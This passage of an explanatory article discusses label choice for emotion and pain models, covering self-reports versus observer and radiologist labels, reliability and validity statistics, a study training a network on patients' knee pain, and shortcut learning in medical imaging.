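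| Collection and quantity | Observers vs. speakers | Best model vs. observers | Best model vs. speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSE, activation | −0.18 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| MuSE, valence | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| IEMOCAP, activation | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| IEMOCAP, valence | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

On MuSE, the models learned to judge activation roughly as observers do, but their judgments predicted almost nothing about how activated the speakers said they felt. The human observers' judgments were no better. Activation comes across mainly in the sound of a voice, and valence more in the words. One plausible explanation, then, is that people can feel agitated and sound calm, but are less likely to describe a miserable event in cheerful terms.

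Adding self-reports to the training data did not reliably help. When El-Tawil and colleagues trained the models further on IEMOCAP's self-reports, the best text model's valence score on MuSE rose from 0.32 to 0.34, and its activation score rose from 0.08 to 0.13. The audio model's valence score fell from 0.26 to 0.04, probably because acted speech is a poor guide to natural speech. On MuSE, general-purpose language models without special training did about as well as the better text models at valence and no better at activation.

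Observers agreed with speakers far more in IEMOCAP than in MuSE. El-Tawil and colleagues think this is likely because MuSE speakers rated themselves right after talking, while IEMOCAP speakers rated themselves later from recordings. People who have just finished talking can still draw on the feeling, but people watching a recording see and hear what any observer would, and may partly judge how they looked. If so, ratings made from recordings are easier to predict because they are closer to observer labels, and a developer who wants to know what people felt should not prefer them for that reason. But the difference in agreement could also have other causes, since IEMOCAP is acted and has ratings for clips of about four seconds, while MuSE is not acted and has ratings for whole monologues. A fair test would have the same speakers rate the same speech right after talking and again from the recording.

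Predictions were much better when the speech mattered to the speaker. The researchers had a language model, gpt-oss-20B, score each sample from 1 to 5 for personal significance, based partly on whether the speaker was describing something real or hypothetical. The same model then predicted valence, with a CCC on MuSE of 0.8 for the most significant samples and 0.49 at the next level, while models scored near zero at the two lowest levels. On IEMOCAP it reached 0.7 and 0.65 at the top two levels, compared with about 0.25 at the bottom. El-Tawil and colleagues did not report this breakdown for activation because the predictions were too unreliable.

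This result could help a developer decide when to trust observer labels, but it needs checking. A language model, rather than the speakers, rated how significant the content was, and the researchers looked over only a tenth of its scores for obvious errors. Significant speech may also have been mostly very happy or very unhappy, and such extremes are easier to tell apart. The researchers found that significance barely correlated with valence, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because the two extremes could offset each other in the correlation. Comparing samples with an equal spread of valence would show how much of the improvement remains.

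### Emotion in writing

Observers have even less information when they read a post. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who labeled their own posts with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". Six other people then labeled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models also labeled the posts.

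| Who labeled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Precision is the share of a labeler's choices that the author had also made, recall is the share of the author's choices that the labeler found, and F1 combines the two. Each is averaged over the emotions. The language models scored higher only on recall. They found more of the emotions that the author had chosen, but when they named an emotion they were right no more often than people similar to the author. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better. People did slightly better when they were similar to the author, and the models improved only marginally when given the author's demographic details.

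Li and colleagues treat the writers' own labels as the gold standard, but they asked writers which emotions a post expressed, and some of the posts were up to a year old. A writer who was furious while composing a polite post might reasonably have left out anger. The comparison therefore measures how well others identify what writers think they expressed, which may differ from what the writers felt when they wrote the post.

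### Pain models that learn from faces

Many systems that recognize pain from faces learn from coded muscle movements rather than from anyone's rating of the pain. The usual code is the Facial Action Coding System, which breaks facial expressions into 44 small movements. Prkachin and Hammal (2021), in *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior*, explain that the system takes about 100 hours to learn and roughly 100 minutes to apply to each minute of video. The coders are experts in faces, and they score how strongly each movement appears, usually from 0 to 5.

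A formula then turns a few of these movements into a pain score from 0 to 16:

Score = brow lowering + the larger of (cheek raising, eyelid tightening) + the larger of (nose wrinkling, upper lip raising) + eye closing

Eye closing counts as 0 or 1. Someone who lowers their brows at strength 3, tightens their eyelids at 2, wrinkles their nose at 1 and keeps their eyes open scores 6. A patient who reports knee pain of 8 while sitting with a relaxed face scores 0.

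Lin, Mehraban and colleagues (2025), in *Pain in 3D*, trained a model to predict this score. The benchmark that most researchers use has only 25 people and very few expressions of severe pain, so the team generated 82,500 images of artificial faces. They used software to set the muscle movements in each face and the formula to calculate the label. Because nobody was in pain, the images may well help a model recognize grimaces, but a model cannot learn anything new from them about how grimaces relate to pain.

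Prkachin and Hammal cite a review of 37 studies in which the facial movements in the formula, along with mouth opening, which the formula omits, reliably distinguished painful from painless conditions. Coding facial movements is also useful for patients who cannot report their pain. But high accuracy in an AI system trained on these codes may only mean that it reproduces them. Cascella, Esposito and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for pain assessment via facial expression recognition (2015–2025)*, reviewed 25 studies with accuracies from about 70% to over 90% and found that few had tested their systems on outside data.

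The target leaves out pain that does not show. Ahlers and colleagues also used a scale that adds up scores for facial expression, arm movements and how well a patient tolerates a ventilator. It gave the lowest possible score in 68% of observations of ventilated patients at rest, while nurses rated the pain as zero in only 5%. The nurses may have drawn on what they had seen over the previous hours, which an observer can't learn by watching a face for a minute.

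Treating coded facial movements as the true measure of pain also changes who appears to be wrong. *An Eye Tracking Investigation of Pain Decoding* compares observers' ratings with facial coding instead of self-reports, and concludes that observers tended to overestimate the pain of older adults with dementia. By that standard, a nurse overestimates pain when they give a patient with a relaxed face a high rating because they know the patient has been in pain all night.

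## Testing both labels for reliability and validity

Observers' ratings differ from patients' reports, but that difference doesn't show which label a model should learn from. Patients' scores may be too erratic to make good labels, even if patients are the right people to ask about pain. Radiologists may grade X-rays very consistently, but what they grade may be only loosely related to pain. To choose between the labels, a developer needs to know how much of each one's variation is random error and how closely the rest follows the construct, two quantities that a short formula combines.

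### True value and error

The classical theory of measurement error starts from one equation:

score = true value + error

The "true value" is the average score a person would get if they repeated the measurement endlessly under the same conditions. It can differ from the pain the person feels. For example, a patient who always adds 2 points has a true value 2 points above their pain, because the extra points appear in every repetition. Only the part of the score that changes between repetitions counts as error.

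If the errors are unrelated to the true values, their variances add up to the variance of the scores, and reliability is the true values' share of the total:

reliability = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

If a clinic's pain scores have a variance of 5, of which 3 comes from lasting differences between patients and 2 from error, their reliability is 3/5, or 0.6. The same questionnaire would be less reliable in a clinic whose patients were more alike. If lasting differences contributed only 1 and error still contributed 2, reliability would be 1/3.

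### How reliability limits validity

A developer who wants to predict pain cares about the correlation between the label and the pain itself. Random error is unrelated to pain, so it adds nothing to the covariance between them. It does spread the scores out, which raises their standard deviation (SD) and lowers the correlation:

correlation of label with construct = covariance of true value with construct / (SD of scores × SD of construct)

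Multiplying the top and bottom by the SD of the true values turns the right-hand side into the true values' own correlation with the construct, times the SD of the true values divided by the SD of the scores. Reliability is the square of that ratio of SDs, so:

correlation of label with construct = correlation of true value with construct × √reliability

Suppose, in an invented example, that radiologists' grades have a reliability of 0.9 and true values that correlate with pain at 0.4, while patients' reports have a reliability of 0.6 and true values that correlate with pain at 0.9. A single grade then correlates with pain at 0.4 × √0.9, or 0.38, and a single report at 0.9 × √0.6, or 0.70, so the report is a much better label for pain even though it is less reliable.

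Developers can reduce the noise by averaging several ratings. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings, each with reliability r and independent errors:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Averaging three grades raises their reliability from 0.9 to 0.96, and averaging three reports raises theirs from 0.6 to 0.82. The table shows the resulting correlations with pain.

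| Label | One rating | Average of three | Limit with endless ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's grade | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Patient's report | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

Two more reports from each patient help a good deal here, while two more opinions on each X-ray add almost nothing. The actual gain from the extra reports may be smaller, because a patient who fills in the form three times in one afternoon will remember the first answer, so the errors will not be independent.

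The calculation can't settle the choice by itself, because nobody can observe pain directly to check the 0.4 or the 0.9. But it does show that, with these correlations, a single grade would be the better label only if the reliability of patients' reports fell below 0.18.

### What label error does to a model

Random errors tend to cancel during training, so a model mainly needs more examples to make up for them. Suppose that among knees that look alike on an X-ray, the true pain values have a variance of 4 and random error adds 2. The average of 150 such knees' labels is then as precise as the average of 100 error-free labels.

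In *Automating classification of osteoarthritis according to Kellgren-Lawrence in the knee*, Olsson, Akbarian and colleagues (2021) trained a network on 5,700 X-ray examinations. Two medical students had graded the examinations, one student to each, and a surgeon had checked the hard cases. The researchers then compared the network's output with grades that two senior surgeons had agreed on. Given one healthy knee and one arthritic knee, the network ranked them correctly about 97% of the time. The result fits the theory, but the researchers did not train a second network on cleaner labels for comparison.

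Random error does more harm when developers test a model than when they train it. If patients' reports have a reliability of 0.6, even a model that predicted every true value would correlate with single reports at only √0.6, or about 0.77, and might look mediocre. A developer who can repeat the questionnaire for only some patients should therefore start with those in the test set.

Error that varies with the input or the group is more serious because the model learns it. Patients at one hospital might fill in the form in front of their surgeon and report 2 points less pain than they would in private. If that hospital's X-ray machine also produces slightly darker images, the model will learn to subtract 2 points from its predictions for dark images. If nothing in the images revealed the hospital, and half of all patients came from there, the model would instead predict 1 point too low for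 everyone. Asking the patients again would not expose the error, since they would underreport their pain by the same 2 points each time.

### Checking reliability

Researchers have tested real versions of both labels in the knee example. Patients report their pain on the Knee injury and Osteoarthritis Outcome Score (KOOS), a questionnaire with 42 questions. Nine of them are about pain in the past week, including how much the knee hurts on stairs and in bed at night. Researchers convert the nine answers to a score from 0 to 100, where 100 means no pain, the reverse of the usual 0-to-10 rating. The radiologist's 0-to-4 scale is called the Kellgren-Lawrence grade.

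Medical researchers often judge such measures by COSMIN, a set of standards from an international group that formed in 2005, according to *Measuring what matters in healthcare*. The current version, described by Mokkink, Elsman and Terwee (2024) in *COSMIN guideline for systematic reviews of patient-reported outcome measures version 2.0*, gives criteria for nine properties, including a minimum of 0.70 for reliability. The standards are meant for patients' questionnaires, but *COSMIN systematic review and meta-analysis of the measurement properties*, a review of a psychiatric rating scale, notes that they can also be used for clinicians' ratings.

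The pass marks are conventions, and the three authors revised the guideline mainly by discussing it among themselves. The marks could mislead a developer who applied them mechanically. For example, the invented self-report with a reliability of 0.6 would fail and the invented grade with a reliability of 0.9 would pass, even though the self-report is by far the better label for pain.

Researchers estimate reliability in several ways, and each one detects different errors:

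| Check | What researchers compare | Error it detects | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-retest | One person's answers on two occasions | Day-to-day wavering, careless answers | A habit that affects every answer |
| Within one rater | An expert's two readings of the same case | Lapses, shifting thresholds | The expert's constant strictness |
| Between raters | Different experts' readings of the same case | Differences in strictness or attention | Mistakes the experts share |
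| Internal consistency | Answers to similar questions in one sitting | Quirks of a single question | A bad mood that shifts every answer |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published its current guidance on measuring how patients feel and function in October 2025. The guidance is not binding and concerns trials of medical products, but the same questions arise with training labels. The agency wants the time between test and retest to be long enough for patients to forget their first answers and short enough for their health to stay the same. In *Comparing the Chinese versions of two knee-specific questionnaires (IKDC and KOOS)*, researchers questioned 40 patients again after five to seven days and left out eight who said their condition had changed.

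The usual statistic for a retest is the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between patients / (variance between patients + variance between occasions + variance of random error)

If everyone's scores shift from one occasion to the next, the shift adds to the variance between occasions, which some versions of the ICC leave out. *The simplified Chinese version of the Knee Injury and Osteoarthritis Outcomes Score* reports a high ICC of 0.93 for pain, but it apparently uses a version that ignores such shifts, and the average score rose by 3.5 points between the two sittings.

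Braaksma, Wolterbeek and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of the Psychometric Properties of PROMIS Computer Adaptive Tests*, had 210 Dutch patients answer the KOOS twice, eight days apart on average. The ICC for pain was 0.89, but it was raised by combining patients waiting for a knee replacement with patients who had received one 6 or 12 months earlier. The typical error was 8.1 points. Among the patients still waiting, scores had an SD of 19.7, which implies a reliability of about 0.83 (1 − 8.1²/19.7²) if their typical error was also 8.1 points.

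*The Dutch version of the knee injury and osteoarthritis outcome score* shows the same effect. Patients with mild arthritis answered more consistently than patients with moderate arthritis, with a typical error of 7.2 points versus 9.0. But their ICC was lower, 0.80 versus 0.87, because they differed less from one another. A developer should therefore estimate reliability among the patients the model will serve.

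For grades, researchers usually report kappa, the measure used above for the side effects of cancer treatment:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two radiologists each called 90% of knees healthy at random, they would agree on 82%. If they agree on 91%, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. *The prevalence of and demographic factors associated with radiographic knee osteoarthritis* reports that two radiologists in a Korean national survey agreed on 95% of knees in 2011 and 90% in 2012, but weighted kappa rose from 0.74 to 0.84.

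Weighted kappa ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 over the survey's four years. *Bone shape mediates the relationship between sex and incident knee osteoarthritis* reports a kappa of 0.7 for the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study whose X-rays researchers often use to train models. In *Relation between phalangeal bone mineral density and radiographic knee osteoarthritis*, two orthopedists had a kappa of 0.85 with each other, but one of them had a kappa of only 0.68 when grading the same 40 X-rays twice. It is odd for a reader to agree more with a colleague than with their own earlier reading, and the difference may be due to chance because the sample is so small.

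On these figures, patients' KOOS pain scores are about as reliable as radiologists' grades, so a developer would lose little reliability by choosing the better measure of pain. Kappa and the ICC are not strictly comparable, but the way researchers collected the figures probably favors the X-ray. Patients' pain may really change in eight days, and the ICC counts that change as error. Radiologists reread the same image, so kappa leaves out any variation from repositioning the knee and retaking the X-ray.

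When the radiologists in the Korean survey differed by one grade, the survey recorded the higher one. This biases the grades of ambiguous knees upward, which kappa does not show, and a model trained on those grades would learn the same bias. Experts can also agree far less than these radiologists did, as when psychiatrists rated chatbots' answers (see below).

Internal consistency is the easiest check because it needs only one sitting, which may be why it is easy to overrate. The usual statistic, Cronbach's alpha, rises with the number of questions. *Construct validity and reliability of the Finnish version of the Knee Injury* reports an alpha of 0.89 for its nine pain questions, but nine questions can reach that figure with an average correlation between pairs of only 0.47. The FDA warns that such figures may not be enough on their own. Alpha is also the wrong test for a score that combines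 separate qualities. For example, a rating of a chatbot's helpfulness could reasonably add up accuracy, clarity and tone even if accurate answers were no clearer than inaccurate ones.

### Whether the questions cover the construct

Content validity means that a measure includes everything important about the construct, leaves out what is irrelevant, and makes sense to the people who use it. Mokkink and colleagues rank it first among the nine properties and advise reviewers to reject a questionnaire that clearly lacks it, without testing the other properties. They cite a review in which only 27% of 54 diabetes questionnaires had sufficient content validity.

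Researchers test this mostly by talking to people. In a cognitive interview, patients explain what they think each question means and how they chose their answer. Traerup, Larsen and Elsøe (2024), in *The Knee injury and Osteoarthritis Outcome Score (KOOS) for lateral tibial plateau*, had patients with knee fractures rank the relevance of every KOOS question, since a questionnaire that suits arthritis may not suit a broken bone. Collins, Prinsen and colleagues (2016), in *Knee Injury and Osteoarthritis Outcome Score (KOOS)*, reviewed 37 papers and judged the KOOS's content validity adequate, provided researchers use the sections that fit the patients' age and condition.

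The criteria for Kellgren-Lawrence grades do not include pain. *Co-Expression and Co-Localization of Cartilage Glycoproteins CHI3L1 and Lubricin in Osteoarthritic Cartilage* describes grade 1 as doubtful narrowing of the joint space and possible bony spurs, grade 2 as definite spurs and possible narrowing, and grade 4 as large spurs, marked narrowing, severe hardening of the bone and definite deformity. Grades 1 and 2 therefore differ partly in how sure the person reading the X-ray is. Olsson and colleagues found that their network had the most trouble telling these two grades apart, and they blame vague definitions for the difficulty that both people and networks have with the middle grades.

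The grade is an incomplete measure even of joint damage. Olsson and colleagues mention criticism that it neglects arthritis behind the kneecap, and cite a comparison in which another grading scale detected arthritis in the main knee joint twice as often. A model trained to predict the grade reproduces these omissions.

A developer also cannot fix the problem by asking radiologists to estimate pain. The FDA strongly discourages reports in which someone else estimates a feeling that only the patient can know, such as the intensity of an itch. If the patient cannot answer, it prefers a record of what an observer saw, such as how often a child scratched. The label then measures scratching, and the developer has to show separately that scratching reflects the itch.

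### Whether the scores behave as they should

To test construct validity, researchers state in advance how the scores should relate to other measures if the scores reflect the construct, and then compare these predictions with the results. Mokkink and colleagues require at least 75% of the results to match the predictions.

The predictions have to be able to fail. *Knee Injury and Osteoarthritis Outcome Score*, which tested an Indonesian translation of the KOOS questionnaire on 51 people, reports a correlation of 0.51 between KOOS pain and a general health survey. This is only weak evidence that the score measures pain, because many other complaints would also correlate with general health. Braaksma and colleagues tested 91 predictions about a newer family of questionnaires, and expected its pain measures to correlate above 0.7 with measures of physical function as well as with other pain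 measures. The prediction is reasonable because patients in pain move less, but a questionnaire that measured only difficulty in moving might also pass. They also predicted higher correlations between measures of the same construct than between measures of different ones, which is a better test of whether a pain score measures pain.

Random error lowers these correlations, and researchers can correct for it by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With a reliability of 0.89 for KOOS pain and about 0.7 for the X-ray grade, the two should correlate at about 0.79 if their true values measure exactly the same thing. If a clinic found a correlation of 0.3, random error could not explain why it was so low, since the corrected figure would still be only 0.38. The FDA adds that correlations shrink when a study includes a narrow range of patients,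 such as only those awaiting surgery.

Another test compares groups that ought to differ. In Braaksma and colleagues' study, patients awaiting a knee replacement had an average KOOS pain score of 47, and a separate group six months after the operation averaged 79. The difference is large and in the expected direction, though some patients may have reported less pain because they expected the operation to work. The FDA wants researchers to choose clinically distinct groups instead of splitting a sample at its median, which would separate patients who hardly differ.

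The X-ray grade does poorly on the equivalent test for pain, since in some of the studies Bedson and Croft reviewed, most people with visible arthritis had no pain. *Artificial intelligence in diagnosis of knee osteoarthritis and prediction of arthroplasty outcomes* (Lee, Chan and colleagues, 2022) notes that the decision to operate depends mainly on symptoms rather than X-rays. It also describes a model that learned to predict knee replacement directly from X-rays and did better than models based on the standard grades. X-rays therefore seem to contain useful information that the grades leave out.

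### Whether the scores register change

A responsive measure changes when what it measures changes. Collins and colleagues found that KOOS scores improved more after surgery, especially knee replacement, than after other treatments, as expected. For a related questionnaire on kneecap pain, *Cross-cultural translation and validation of the Spanish version of the patellofemoral pain* reports a correlation of 0.64 between changes in the score and patients' ratings of how much they had changed. The same patients supplied the scores and the ratings, so a wish to please the clinic could have raised both.

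The Kellgren-Lawrence grade can't track changes in pain from week to week, because a painkiller can work within days without changing the bony spurs. That is acceptable in a measure of joint damage, but it rules the grade out as a label for a model that is supposed to show whether a treatment has relieved pain.

Even a responsive score may be too noisy to show that one patient has improved. The smallest detectable change is the difference between two scores that random error alone would rarely produce:

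smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × typical error

The √2 appears because both scores contain error, and the 1.96 sets the usual 95% threshold. With a typical error of 8.1 points, the result for KOOS pain is 22.5 points. A patient whose score rises from 50 to 65 may have improved, or may just have answered differently.

Mokkink and colleagues pass a questionnaire on this test only if the smallest change that matters to patients is larger than the smallest change it can detect. For the emergency patients described earlier, the smallest change that mattered would be 13 to 17 points on a 100-point scale. The Finnish study of the KOOS puts the smallest detectable change at 21.3 points for one patient. For a group it is only 2.8 points, because errors cancel in an average. If knee patients are similar to the emergency patients, KOOS pain fails for individuals but does much better for groups.

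A developer can therefore train a model on scores that are too noisy to track one patient. The noise matters more if the model must predict the change in each patient's pain, because each label then contains the errors of two scores. KOOS pain also has a ceiling. In Braaksma and colleagues' study, 8.4% of patients already had the best possible score, so their scores could not show further improvement.

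The FDA addresses how much change is meaningful in a separate guidance document. *Update on FDA's COA Qualification Program, ISTAND Program, and Patient-Focused Drug Development* (Reasner, Sekar and Bent, 2026) lists that document only as a draft from 2023, so for now developers have to justify their own threshold, preferably by asking patients like those the model will serve.

### Whether a score means the same in every group

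Two people in equal pain should get the same score whatever their age, sex or language. To test this, researchers compare the answers to each question from people in different groups who have the same overall score. For example, people in single-story houses might report little pain on the stairs because they rarely climb any. The researchers could then reword the question or drop it.

If one group understates its pain equally on all nine questions, the answers are still consistent with each other, so this test does not detect the bias. Detecting that kind of bias requires outside evidence.

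Collins and colleagues concluded in 2016 that the KOOS needed more research on whether it works the same way across cultures. The Finnish, Dutch and Chinese retests show that patients answer each translation consistently, but they don't show that a score of 60 means the same amount of pain in all three languages. A developer who pools the translations therefore risks training the model to treat differences in wording as differences in pain.

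### Why radiologists' agreement says little about pain

Agreement among radiologists shows that they apply the scale in the same way, but not that their scores measure pain. In the formula, when reliability is perfect, the observed correlation with pain equals the correlation between the true values, which could be zero.

Researchers sometimes overlook that graders can agree and still be wrong, even when joint damage is all they want to measure. The cartilage study that spells out the grades had two investigators apply them and treated the results as correct if the two did not differ significantly, but both could have made the same mistake. A model's agreement with radiologists adds little more evidence that the grades are correct. Lee and colleagues describe a model that reached a kappa of 0.83 with expert grades, about as high as surgeons reach with each other, which shows that it learned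 to grade X-rays as experts do.

The FDA asks for more evidence where there is more doubt. It divides the case for a measure into eight parts, including whether random error dominates the scores and whether the scores correspond to something that matters in patients' lives. For a developer who wants to predict pain from X-ray grades, the main doubt is whether the grades correspond to what patients feel, and another study of agreement between radiologists would not reduce that doubt.

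### A checklist for either label

| Question | What a failure implies |
|---|---|
| Do people give the same answer again when nothing has changed? | Average several answers or collect more examples. If the feeling itself fluctuates, ask about a shorter period. |
| Do different raters agree? | Have each rater repeat some cases. If their own answers waver, average them. If those are stable, find out what standard each rater is using. |
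| Do the questions cover the construct, and do people understand them? | Rewrite the questions or choose another label. More data will not help. |
| Do the scores relate to other measures as predicted? | The label may measure something else. Do not train on it until the reason is clear. |
| Do the scores change when the construct changes? | Do not use the label to predict or judge the effect of a treatment. |
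| Is the smallest important change larger than the smallest detectable one? | The label may still do for training and for group averages, but one pair of scores cannot show whether a patient has improved. |
| Does the same score mean the same thing in every group? | Fix or drop the questions at fault and check the model's errors group by group. More data will entrench the difference. |

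## A worked case: training on patients' pain instead of radiologists' grades

Black Americans with knee arthritis tend to report more pain than white Americans whose X-rays have the same Kellgren-Lawrence grade. The extra pain could come from outside the knee, for example from stress, isolation or other illnesses. It could also come from damage inside the knee that the grade leaves out. The cause affects which treatment is appropriate, because psychological and social support addresses causes outside the knee, while physical therapy, drugs and surgery address causes inside it.

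Most earlier researchers compared patients with equal grades, found that a large racial gap in pain remained, and attributed it to causes in patients' lives rather than in their knees. That reasoning holds only if the grade captures all the damage that hurts, which is doubtful because the scale dates from 1957 and was developed on white British patients. Pierson and colleagues (2021) tested the assumption by training a network to predict patients' own reports of pain from their X-rays. If the X-rays contain signs of pain that the grade omits, and Black patients' knees have more of them, then the racial gap should be smaller between patients with equal predictions than between patients with equal grades.

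### The patients and the network

The X-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Its researchers enrolled 4,796 people aged 45 to 79 who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it, and followed them for years with X-rays, MRI scans and questionnaires. Pierson and colleagues used five visits spread over four years and excluded patients with missing data, leaving 4,172 patients and 36,369 observations. Each observation is one knee at one visit, with a radiologist's grade and a KOOS pain score, on which 100 means no pain.

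They set aside 1,295 patients, with 11,320 observations, for the final test and developed the network on the other 2,877. They split the data by patient because the same knee can appear five times. If some of a patient's X-rays had been in the training data and others in the test, the network could have scored well by matching knees it had already processed, without learning anything general about pain.

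The network was a ResNet-18, a standard image model with 18 layers that starts out trained on everyday photographs. Its input is an X-ray of both knees, flipped where necessary so that the knee in question is always on the right. Pierson and colleagues trained it to make this quantity as small as possible:

(reported pain − predicted pain)² + λ × the sum, over 19 features, of (radiologist's score − predicted score)²

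The 19 features are the Kellgren-Lawrence grade and 18 finer readings, such as bony spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The weight λ sets how much they count. The researchers added the features to steer the network toward medically meaningful patterns, but they chose between versions of the network only by how well each predicted the pain patients reported. Radiologists' labels therefore helped to train the model, though once trained, it needs only the X-ray.

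When Pierson and colleagues trained the same kind of network on radiologists' grades instead, its output accounted for 87% of the variation in the grades.

### Redoing the main calculation

Among the test patients, Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than those of the other patients, 97% of whom were white. To adjust for severity, Pierson and colleagues fitted a straight-line formula that predicts pain from a patient's group and a severity score. The gap that remains is then:

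remaining gap = raw gap − slope × difference in average severity between the groups

The slope is how much worse pain gets, within a group, for each extra point of severity. When the severity score is the radiologists' grade, converted to the same scale as pain, the product of slope and difference is 0.9 points. That leaves a gap of 9.7, so the grade accounts for 9% of the original gap. When the severity score is the network's prediction, the product is 4.5 points and the remaining gap is 6.1, so the prediction accounts for 43%. (The percentages come from unrounded figures.)

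| Groups compared | Raw gap | Gap after adjusting for grade | Gap after adjusting for prediction | Share due to grade | Share due to prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
| Income below $50,000 and above | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
| No college degree and degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

The 95% ranges for the racial gap are 3% to 16% for the grade and 33% to 56% for the prediction, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The three rows are not independent evidence, though, because 63% of the Black patients had low incomes, compared with 34% of the others.

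Random error in the grade makes its share of the gap look a little too small, because noise in a severity score flattens the slope. If the grade's reliability is about 0.7, correcting for this error would raise the 0.9 points to about 1.3, or 12% of the gap, which is still far below 43%.

The network is much less accurate for individual patients. Its predictions account for 16% of the variation in pain, against 10% for the grade. Pain scores in the data have a standard deviation of 16.2 points, so a prediction is typically off by about 15 points, hardly better than giving everyone the average score. A physician who wants to know how much a patient's knee hurts should therefore still ask the patient. The result for groups can still hold, because errors about individuals largely cancel in a comparison of group averages.

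### Later pain, surgery and the missing patients

Among patients with equal pain at the first visit, those for whom the model predicted pain one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits. The prediction was also related to later worsening of the radiologist's grade. This effect was tiny, at 0.07 standard deviations, but it is useful evidence because it cannot come from how patients fill in questionnaires.

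Pierson and colleagues then simulated a change in who might qualify for a knee replacement. Under the first rule, a knee qualified if its pain score was 86.1 or worse and its grade was 3 or 4. The second rule replaced the grade with the network's prediction, divided into five bands that each held as many knees as the corresponding grade. Both rules therefore counted the same number of knees as badly damaged, but the two sets of knees differed. The share of knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22% among Black patients, from 10% to 13% among patients with low incomes, and from 9% to 14% among those without a degree.

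The doubling is easy to overread. In the study, a score of 86.1 counts as "severe pain" on a scale where 100 means no pain, but the patients awaiting a knee replacement in Braaksma and colleagues' study averaged 47. Many knees that qualified in the simulation probably belonged to people no surgeon would consider operating on. Surgeons also don't follow a fixed cutoff on the grade, although patients with higher grades are more likely to get surgery. And no patient's treatment changed, so the simulation cannot show whether the newly eligible patients would have benefited. Access is still a concern, because Black patients in the data had 22% lower odds of having knee surgery than other patients and more than twice the odds of taking opioids.

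In another experiment, the researchers removed every Black patient from the training data. For comparison, they made five training sets of the same size by removing other patients at random. The network trained without Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, while the networks trained on the mixed sets averaged 4.9 times as much. If the grade accounts for 9%, these are roughly 21% and 44% of the gap. Pierson and colleagues conclude that a diverse training set teaches a network about causes of pain that are more common in underserved patients. The results could also have a less welcome explanation, depending on what else a network can extract from an X-ray.

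### Predicting beer from a knee

The evidence most awkward for the pain study comes from the same X-rays. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. According to Witherspoon (2025), in *Beer, beans, and medicine*, they used more than 25,000 X-rays from 4,789 patients in the Osteoarthritis Initiative. They took the training labels from what patients said about their diets. The networks were ResNet-18s, as in the pain study.

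The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. An AUC of 0.73 means that, given one patient who avoids beer and one who doesn't, the network ranks them correctly 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain* (Hill, Byrum and colleagues, 2023) had earlier reported an AUC of 0.78 for extreme pain, which is not far above the figure for beer. A respectable AUC is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned anything about knees.

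The networks predicted beer drinking through shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in this collection without reflecting the construct. Nobody thinks that beer itself leaves a mark on the joint. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don’t* reports that the researchers traced the shortcuts to differences between clinical sites and X-ray equipment, among other things, and had little success removing them because the networks picked up other patterns instead. The networks could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. Some shortcuts may involve the patient's body. For instance, women may avoid beer more often than men and have smaller knees.

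The clinical site is an especially easy shortcut. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, found that a ResNet-18 could identify with over 95% accuracy which center had taken one of these X-rays, and that patients' characteristics and outcomes differed between centers. A network can therefore use visual features of a center's images, such as the slight darkness in the earlier hospital example, to predict that center's average pain. If a center whose patients report more pain also treats more Black patients, the average prediction for Black patients will rise. Adjusting for the prediction will then shrink the racial gap, even though the darkness is unrelated to the condition of patients' knees.

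Similar shortcuts turn up elsewhere in medicine. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) cites models that recognized a collapsed lung by the chest drain doctors had inserted to treat it, and a study in which the scanner used strongly predicted hip fracture. A drain is a particularly bad clue for a diagnostic model because it is missing from the patients who still need a diagnosis.

Hill, Koback and Schilling, quoted in Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, caution that a network's ability to learn a shortcut "merely establishes potential" and does not prove that a network trained for another task uses it. The beer result shifts the burden of proof onto anyone who claims to have found something new in an image, but it does not refute the pain result.

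### Reading race from an image

Race is the most important shortcut here because the main result concerns a racial gap. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from several kinds of scan. On X-rays from outside the training data, the AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99. Radiologists generally believe they cannot tell a patient's race from such images.

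The researchers found no simple explanation. Body mass index (weight adjusted for height) alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave about 0.65. In most cases, one ninth of a chest X-ray was almost as informative as the whole image. Even at 4 by 4 pixels, the networks did better than chance, so cropping or blurring an image does not reliably remove the information.

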